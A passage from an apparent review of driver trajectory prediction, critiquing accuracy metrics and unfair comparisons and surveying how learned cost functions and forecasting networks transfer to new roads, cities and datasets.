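Khakpour and colleagues describe their game's errors as comparable to those of networks that make a single prediction. They cite final errors at six seconds of 8.65 to 11.21 m for those networks on nuScenes, and 8.41 m for the game. However, the game was given the route, and its vehicles were slow. At their average speed of 3.2 m/s, they would cover about 19 m in six seconds, so the game's final error is over 40% of that distance.

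| Comparison | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin sampling and iLQR, in the tests by Xu and colleagues | Yes | Same features, scenes and information |
| Learned cost and the Laplace method | Partly | Same information, but features that suit the Laplace method badly |
| Learned cost and GAIL | No | Only the learned cost had hand-crafted features and could plan with the neighbours' futures |
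| Game and maximum-entropy IRL, in the tests by Khakpour and colleagues | Mostly | Same information, but the game had separate parameters for each group of drivers |
| Two networks on the same benchmark | Mostly | Same hidden test scenes, but some entries combine several models or use sensor data |
| Learned cost on a highway and a network on Argoverse 2 or Waymo | No | Different roads, horizons, measures and information |

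A fair test would run inverse optimal control on one of these benchmarks with the same history and map as the networks. The method would have to predict the neighbours' motion and choose the goals itself, and submit the same number of predicted trajectories as the networks.

### What position error misses

Position error combines mistakes about where a car goes with mistakes about when it gets there. The game's errors in Washington were mostly errors of timing. At 3.2 m/s, a car that is 7 m from its predicted position is about two seconds early or late. The same delay on a freeway at 30 m/s would produce an error of 60 m, so position errors from fast and slow traffic are hard to compare. An error of 2 m to the side is also more serious than one of 2 m along an empty lane, which causes no difficulty, because the car may be in someone else's lane.

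Forecasts with similar position errors can also differ greatly in smoothness. When Khakpour and colleagues gave the models the end point, SUMO had a slightly lower position error than the game, but its jerk error was almost eight times as large because SUMO changes acceleration abruptly. A low acceleration or jerk error does not by itself show that a model drives like a person, because a model that always predicts constant speed has an acceleration error no larger than the driver's own acceleration, which is small in ordinary traffic. With the end point unknown, maximum-entropy IRL had lower acceleration and jerk errors than the game but a higher position error.

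Position error also doesn't measure whether predicted vehicles collide. With the end point known, maximum-entropy IRL had a position error of 4.16 m, compared with 4.33 m for the game. But it brought the centres of two vehicles within 2 m of each other in four of 90 pairs, compared with one for the game and none for the real drivers. Forecasting networks also predict collisions. Waymo's overlap rate, which measures how often predicted road users overlap with others, is between 17% and 22% for the methods that *RetroMotion* compares on the joint task. QCNeXt has the lowest final error of these methods but a higher overlap rate than several of the others.

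Xu and colleagues tested their model in six artificial scenes. When the car ahead braked suddenly and the next lane was free, the predicted car changed lane, passed and returned. When cars on both sides blocked its way, it braked. No recorded driver faced the same scenes, so these responses show only that the model can produce plausible manoeuvres.

Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fatality-Aware Benchmark of Probabilistic Reaction Prediction*, propose a score that takes danger into account. They start with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each manoeuvre's predicted probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). They then weight the probability given to each wrong manoeuvre by how much its danger differs from that of the real one. They measure danger as one divided by the time to collision.

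For example, suppose a driver can yield, hold speed or accelerate, with dangers of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 per second, and holds speed. Two models both assign this a probability of 0.5. The first assigns the other 0.5 to accelerating, which is a false alarm, and the second assigns it to yielding, which underestimates the danger. Both have a plain Brier score of 0.17, but the weighted score is 0.27 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

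The total score measures the size of the difference in danger but not its direction, so it can penalise needless caution more than a missed danger. The separate scores that Zhan and colleagues also report for false alarms and missed dangers are therefore more informative than the total.

On merges from NGSIM, inverse reinforcement learning had the worst unweighted Brier score, 0.182, compared with 0.140 for a hidden Markov model and 0.110 for a neural network. It had the best total with the danger weights, but these are the same scores given earlier for the hierarchical model of yielding and passing, so they are not independent evidence for learned costs. Zhan and colleagues caution that the results apply to these implementations and do not show that one type of method is better in general.

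All these scores compare a forecast with a recording that the forecast cannot influence. In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues add that benchmarks usually assume perfect tracking of the surrounding vehicles, and that a better prediction score does not necessarily improve the whole driving system. In the DIPP experiments, for example, the imitation network had the lowest planning error but failed in every replayed scene.

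### Checklist for an accuracy claim

1. Which error does the study report, and at what horizon? An average over six seconds is usually much lower than the error at the end of them.
2. How many guesses did the model make, and did the researchers pick the best one after seeing the answer?
3. Did the model know the neighbours' futures, the end point, the arrival time or the route?
4. Did the researchers measure the error against recorded positions, or against smoothed or fitted ones?
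5. Is there a simple baseline that holds its speed and follows the lane?
6. Did every method have the same information and features, and did the researchers tune each one equally carefully?
7. Is the improvement larger than the variation between training runs or samples of drivers?
8. How large is the error compared with the distance travelled, and how much of it is sideways?
9. How often do the predicted vehicles collide, and could a real car follow their paths?
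10. Did the test vehicles drive on the same road as the training vehicles, perhaps even in the same few minutes?

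## How well learned costs carry over to new scenes

So far, nearly every model has predicted vehicles on the same roads where its training data were recorded. An automated car also has to predict drivers at junctions that nobody has recorded. Researchers learn a cost function instead of forecasting trajectories directly partly because they hope it will still describe drivers' behavior at those junctions.

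### Why a cost might transfer

Weights learned on one road can predict driving on another if drivers' preferences stay the same from road to road, the features measure the same things everywhere, and a planner that minimises the cost adapts the path and speed to the new geometry.

Suppose a driver likes to travel at 15 m/s but dislikes sideways acceleration, so that the cost at each moment is (v − 15)² + w(v²/r)², where v is the speed and r is the radius of the bend. If the driver takes a bend with a 50 m radius at 10 m/s, setting the derivative of the cost with respect to v to zero gives w = 6.25. With the same w, the cost on a bend with a 20 m radius is lowest at 6.5 m/s, where the sideways acceleration is 2.1 m/s². Copying the recorded speed of 10 m/s would raise it to 5 m/s².

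However, preferences may not be stable. Wang and colleagues list driving norms and regulations among the things that change between places. If drivers near the 20 m bend minded sideways acceleration half as much, they would take the bend at 7.7 m/s. Local conditions can also be mistaken for preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than local congestion or sensor errors. For example, a cost fitted in a traffic jam may imply that drivers do not mind driving slowly.

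Features can also change meaning between scenes. The nearest obstacle is usually a moving car on a freeway but may be a parked one on a city street. Khakpour and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring position relative to each vehicle's lane route, so that the map determines only where a turn takes place (*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions*, 2026). Recorded paths typically deviate from these routes by 0.30 m, mostly in turns, so a map with differently drawn routes would shift the feature's values.

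Xu and colleagues normalise their features with divisors that they recompute for each data set. If the mean distance to the nearest obstacle is 20 m on a freeway and 5 m in a city, the same weight makes each metre count four times as much in the city. A researcher transferring the weights therefore has to keep the original divisors.

The planner may also fail to adapt to a new road, either because it does not generate the manoeuvre required or because it settles in a poor local minimum. Weights tuned to a short run of Langevin sampling may stop working if the new scene needs a longer run. Some evidence suggests that replanning helps. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving policies from Singapore performed much better in Boston and Pittsburgh after adapting to each city with the reward function unchanged. This result supports replanning, but it does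 not test whether a cost inferred from drivers stays valid.

Even if all three premises hold, the recordings may not determine the weights that matter on the new road. In the example, sideways acceleration on a straight road is zero at any speed, so recordings made there fit any value of w. On the first bend, the model would predict 15 m/s if w = 0 and a very low speed if w is large. Lazzati and Metelli point out that many methods pick one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, which works in a new environment only if that reward happens to be a good choice. Planning for the least favourable reward avoids relying on luck but can be too cautious, so they average over the rewards that fit.

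*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of learning a cost function from drivers on a closed test track and then using it to drive on city streets. If the track has no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, the data can't determine the cost weights for either, no matter how many laps the drivers complete.

### From weak tests to strong ones

How much a test reveals about transfer depends on what is new in the test data.

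| Test data | What is new to the model | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one road | Individual trajectories | Any dependence on the road, and possibly on the same few minutes of traffic |
| New drivers on the same road | The people | Weights that suit only this road |
| New road layout | The geometry | Local habits, map errors and sensor errors |
| New city or sensors | Norms, maps and measurement errors | Which of these changes caused a loss |
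| Rare events | Behaviour close to a collision, or unusual manoeuvres | Errors in ordinary driving |

Rare events are a separate problem from new locations. They can happen on a familiar road, and a model that handles ordinary traffic in a new city may still fail when a car ahead brakes hard.

Xu and colleagues split each data set at random, so their main results belong in the first row. Their NGSIM data contain 831 five-second scenes from 45 minutes of recording, but only 540 would fit end to end. Unless they divided the road into sections, some scenes must overlap in time, and a random split could put the same seconds of traffic in both the training and the test data.

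They did not train on one highway and test on the other, which would have been informative because the highways differ in their curves and accelerations. There is even less evidence that the neural costs carry over to new scenes, since Xu and colleagues tested them only on the Massachusetts data.

The six artificial scenes described earlier cover unusual events: two sudden stops by the car ahead, two cut-ins, in which the predicted car slowed down to let the other car in, and two sharp curves, on which it followed the lane. They are weak evidence that the learned weights transfer, because the team judged the plotted trajectories by eye and a simple car-following rule would also brake for a cut-in.

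Khakpour and colleagues predicted the trajectories of held-out vehicles using the average parameters of each vehicle's group. The held-out vehicles came from the same four intersections as the training vehicles, so this test belongs in the second row.

### From a roundabout to other roads

Wu and colleagues ran the clearest direct test on a new layout. They trained four methods on roundabout recordings and tested them, without retraining, on merging scenes with different road structures. The table gives the mean distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions.

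| Method | Free driving, familiar road | Free driving, new roads | Interacting cars, familiar road | Interacting cars, new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed planner set | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Repeated optimisation | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

For interacting cars, the fixed planner set was almost as accurate in the new scene. Its error rose from 0.066 m to 0.072 m, but this increase is too small to interpret because Wu and colleagues also report 0.072 m for the same method on the familiar roundabout in another experiment. However, the test was easy. The planner was given each car's start and goal, and the recordings covered only the short time when the two cars were interacting, so there was little room for a large error.

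In free driving, the error of the fixed planner set rose 3.5-fold. The other two methods with hand-crafted features had similar increases, 3.1-fold and 3.9-fold, although they fit the weights in very different ways. This suggests a shared cause, such as features that suit the new roads less well or test trips that are longer or harder. A model trained on the new roads would have helped separate these explanations, but Wu and colleagues do not report one. They also do not state which roads they used or how many trajectories they tested.

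Guided cost learning uses neural networks and no hand-crafted features. Its error rose 12.5-fold in free driving, from 3.73 m on the familiar road to 46.70 m on the new one, and threefold with interacting cars. Its only inputs were trajectories, so it had no description of the new road. It also had only 80 training trajectories for free driving and 150 pairs for interaction, which is very few for a network, and its error on the familiar road shows that it had not learned to predict driving well there either.

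Factors other than the learned cost also helped the methods with hand-crafted features. In the fixed planner set, for example, every candidate trajectory follows the new road's lanes, avoids collisions and ends at the recorded goal. The same planner with equal weights on all the features would be a useful baseline. If its error on the new roads were also about 0.8 m, the planner would explain most of the transfer.

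Wu and colleagues also computed likelihood scores for every method's cost on the same planner candidates, which removes part of this advantage. Higher scores are better. On the new roads, the log-likelihood of the recorded trajectories in free driving was −400 for the fixed planner set and −3,140 for guided cost learning. With interacting cars, the scores were −572 and −2,899. The network's cost was worse even when the planner supplied the trajectories.

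These results support hand-crafted features over a network given neither those features nor a map, at least when data are scarce. Wu and colleagues did not test a network that takes hand-crafted features as input, such as Xu and colleagues' MLP, so the results don't show how one would perform.

### A neural cost on German roads

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* adds evidence on how a neural cost carries over to a new country. The model uses camera images to plan the automated car's own trajectory. A sampler generates 512 trajectories that the car could physically follow, and a network assigns each a cost. Training requires the human driver's trajectory to have a lower cost than the sampled ones by some margin. The margin grows with a sampled trajectory's distance from the human one, and rises sharply if the sampled trajectory collides or leaves the road. The method is not pure inverse optimal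 control, because training also uses information about which trajectories are unsafe.

The team trained the model on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and applied it without retraining to 465 driving logs from Germany, about 2.6 hours of driving. They compared it with SparseDrive-S, a network of about the same size that outputs the car's future positions directly. Position errors are averages over one, two and three seconds.

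| Measure | Model | nuScenes | German logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | Learned cost | 0.71 m | 2.31 m |
| | SparseDrive-S | 0.61 m | 4.22 m |
| Collision rate | Learned cost | 0.07% | 0.68% |
| | SparseDrive-S | 0.08% | 2.73% |
| Cost AUC | Learned cost | 0.86 | 0.63 |

SparseDrive-S was more accurate than the learned-cost model in the region where the models were trained, but its error rose almost sevenfold in Germany, compared with just over threefold for the learned-cost model. Both models have the same kind of image encoder, so the comparison suggests that scoring feasible trajectories transfers better than predicting positions directly.

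The learned cost transferred less well than the plans did. Its AUC of 0.63 means that a randomly chosen unsafe trajectory has a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The sampler probably accounts for much of the remaining position accuracy, since four of five versions trained with different objectives but the same sampler had errors between 2.29 m and 2.36 m on the German logs. The objective mattered more for safety, with collision rates ranging from 0.68% to 1.71% across the five versions.

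The test cannot separate a change in driving from a change in cameras, because the German car had a similar but not identical set of cameras. A network that mislocates the lane will assign the wrong cost even if drivers in both countries have the same preferences. Hand-crafted features computed from a map and accurate tracks would avoid this problem.

Broader training data can also help without a learned cost function. On the same German logs, Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters and much more varied training data, had a lower position error (1.48 m) but a slightly higher collision rate (0.87%).

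*GeoWAM* (2026) describes another direct planner that transfers well. After training on the NAVSIM data set, it had an average error of 1.28 m and a collision rate of 0.24% on nuScenes. Pretraining on additional image sequences reduced these to 0.89 m and 0.12%, better than every planner in the comparison that had trained on nuScenes. However, NAVSIM reuses recordings from nuPlan, a collection that includes both nuScenes cities, so this is mainly a test of new sensors and scenes.

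### How forecasting networks lose accuracy

Forecasting networks have had far more tests of this kind than learned costs. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted three data sets to a common format and trained the same networks on each. The table gives the results for one of the networks, MTR, predicting six seconds ahead. The score is the Brier-minFDE, which is the error in final position for the best of six guesses, plus a penalty for low confidence in that guess.

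| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The fairest way to measure the loss is to compare models on the same test scenes, by reading down a column. On Waymo's scenes, the network trained on nuScenes scored 3.5 times as badly as the one trained on Waymo. On nuScenes' scenes, the network trained on Waymo scored only 8% worse than the one trained on nuScenes. The amount of data does not fully explain this difference. When Feng and colleagues trained another network, AutoBot, on 30,000 samples from each data set, the Waymo version still transferred best on average. They attribute this to variety, since Waymo's data contain about twice as many turns.

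Differences in recording and labelling could explain some of these losses, so Feng and colleagues also compared cities within nuPlan, using 10,000 samples from each. In Pittsburgh, AutoBot scored 2.4 when trained there and 4.1 when trained in Boston. In Singapore, it scored 2.1 when trained there and 3.5 when trained in Pittsburgh. People drive on the left in Singapore, but the 67% loss there is no larger than the 71% loss between the two American cities. A cost based on distance from the lane centre and the lane's direction would not depend on the side of the road, but removing that dependence would not by itself remove most of the loss.

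More data helped with some rare events but not others. Training on all three data sets instead of nuScenes alone reduced MTR's score for right-hand U-turns from 8.13 to 2.98. The score barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.20, for the trajectories that depart most from a simple extrapolation of past motion.

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three networks on one of two driving datasets, Argoverse 2 or Waymo, and tested them on the other. When the largest network, QCNet, was trained on Waymo, the average error of the best of its six predictions was about twice as high on Argoverse 2 as on Waymo. The same error rose by 70% for a much smaller network that represents paths as polynomials, which rules out many physically implausible paths. Yao and colleagues conclude that built-in structure helps transfer, but they had to limit the number of vehicles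 and map elements that QCNet received, which may have made its predictions worse.

They also report the surprising result that training on the larger Waymo set seemed to make transfer worse. This conclusion depends on how the results are compared, as the polynomial network's average errors for a single guess (in metres) show.

| Training data | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
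| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Waymo | 1.46 | 0.82 |

The Waymo scenes are easier for this network, which affects any comparison across a row of the table. The network trained on Argoverse 2 had no higher error on Waymo than on Argoverse 2, while the error of the one trained on Waymo rose 78% on Argoverse 2. Comparing down the columns keeps the test scenes the same. The Argoverse 2 model's error on Waymo was 39% higher than that of the model trained there, and the Waymo model's error on Argoverse 2 was 26% higher. By this measure, training on Waymo transferred slightly better. Wu and colleagues' results allow only the comparison across a row, so their increase from 0.21 m to 0.74 m could also partly reflect a difference in scene difficulty.

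A forecasting network can also transfer well to a new layout. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024) reports that average error rose by about 8% and final error by 10% when a network trained only on intersections was tested on roundabouts. Training on roundabouts and testing on intersections raised error by about 5%. Neural networks that receive a suitable description of the scene therefore don't typically fail as badly on new roads as guided cost learning did.

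Vehicle dynamics may account for part of any advantage of inverse optimal control. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a bicycle model into a forecasting network, trains it on nuPlan's Pittsburgh recordings and tests it on nuScenes. Removing the bicycle model raised the final position error of the best of six predictions from 2.01 m to 2.53 m. Removing the part that separates general map features from local ones raised it to 2.65 m, and removing both raised it to 3.91 m. The network has no cost function, so known dynamics can improve transfer without one.

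### An experiment on neural costs and transfer

Whether a neural-augmented cost transfers as well as a linear one is still an open question, but researchers could answer it with existing recordings. INTERACTION would be a good starting point, since it covers roundabouts, intersections and merges in several countries. The team would hold out one whole site at a time, train on the others, and compare these models:

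- a linear cost with hand-crafted features;
- the same features with equal weights and no training;
- a neural network that receives only those features;
- the linear cost plus a neural correction with a fixed maximum size;
- a neural cost that receives raw states and a map;
- a direct forecasting network with the same history and map.

All the cost-based models should use the same vehicle dynamics and the same optimiser or candidate trajectories. No model should be given the goal or the neighbours' future trajectories, and the divisors used to scale the features should come from the training sites only. The equal-weights model would show how well the planner predicts without learned weights, and comparing the cost-based models with the direct network would show whether inferring a cost helps.

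Each model also needs a second version trained at the test site. Suppose the linear cost has an error of 1.0 m when trained there and 1.1 m when trained elsewhere. If the network on features has errors of 0.9 m and 1.0 m, its error grows by the same amount and it remains more accurate than the linear cost. If its errors are 0.9 m and 1.3 m, the extra flexibility helps only on roads where it was trained. The team should also measure collisions and check whether the learned function still assigns higher costs to unsafe trajectories than to safe ones, because the German results show that this ranking can deteriorate more than the plans suggest.

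The number of sites matters more than the number of trajectories, since all the vehicles at one junction share its layout. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 32 chance of the linear model predicting better at all five held-out sites. Repeating the training from several random starting values would show whether a difference of a few centimetres is real.

Finally, the team should vary the amount of training data, for example by using 80, 800, 8,000 and 80,000 trajectories, adding a larger collection if necessary. If the network on features transfers worse than the linear cost with 80 trajectories but equally well with 8,000, the problem is a shortage of data. If it still transfers worse with 80,000, it has probably learned details of the training roads that the linear cost is too simple to represent.
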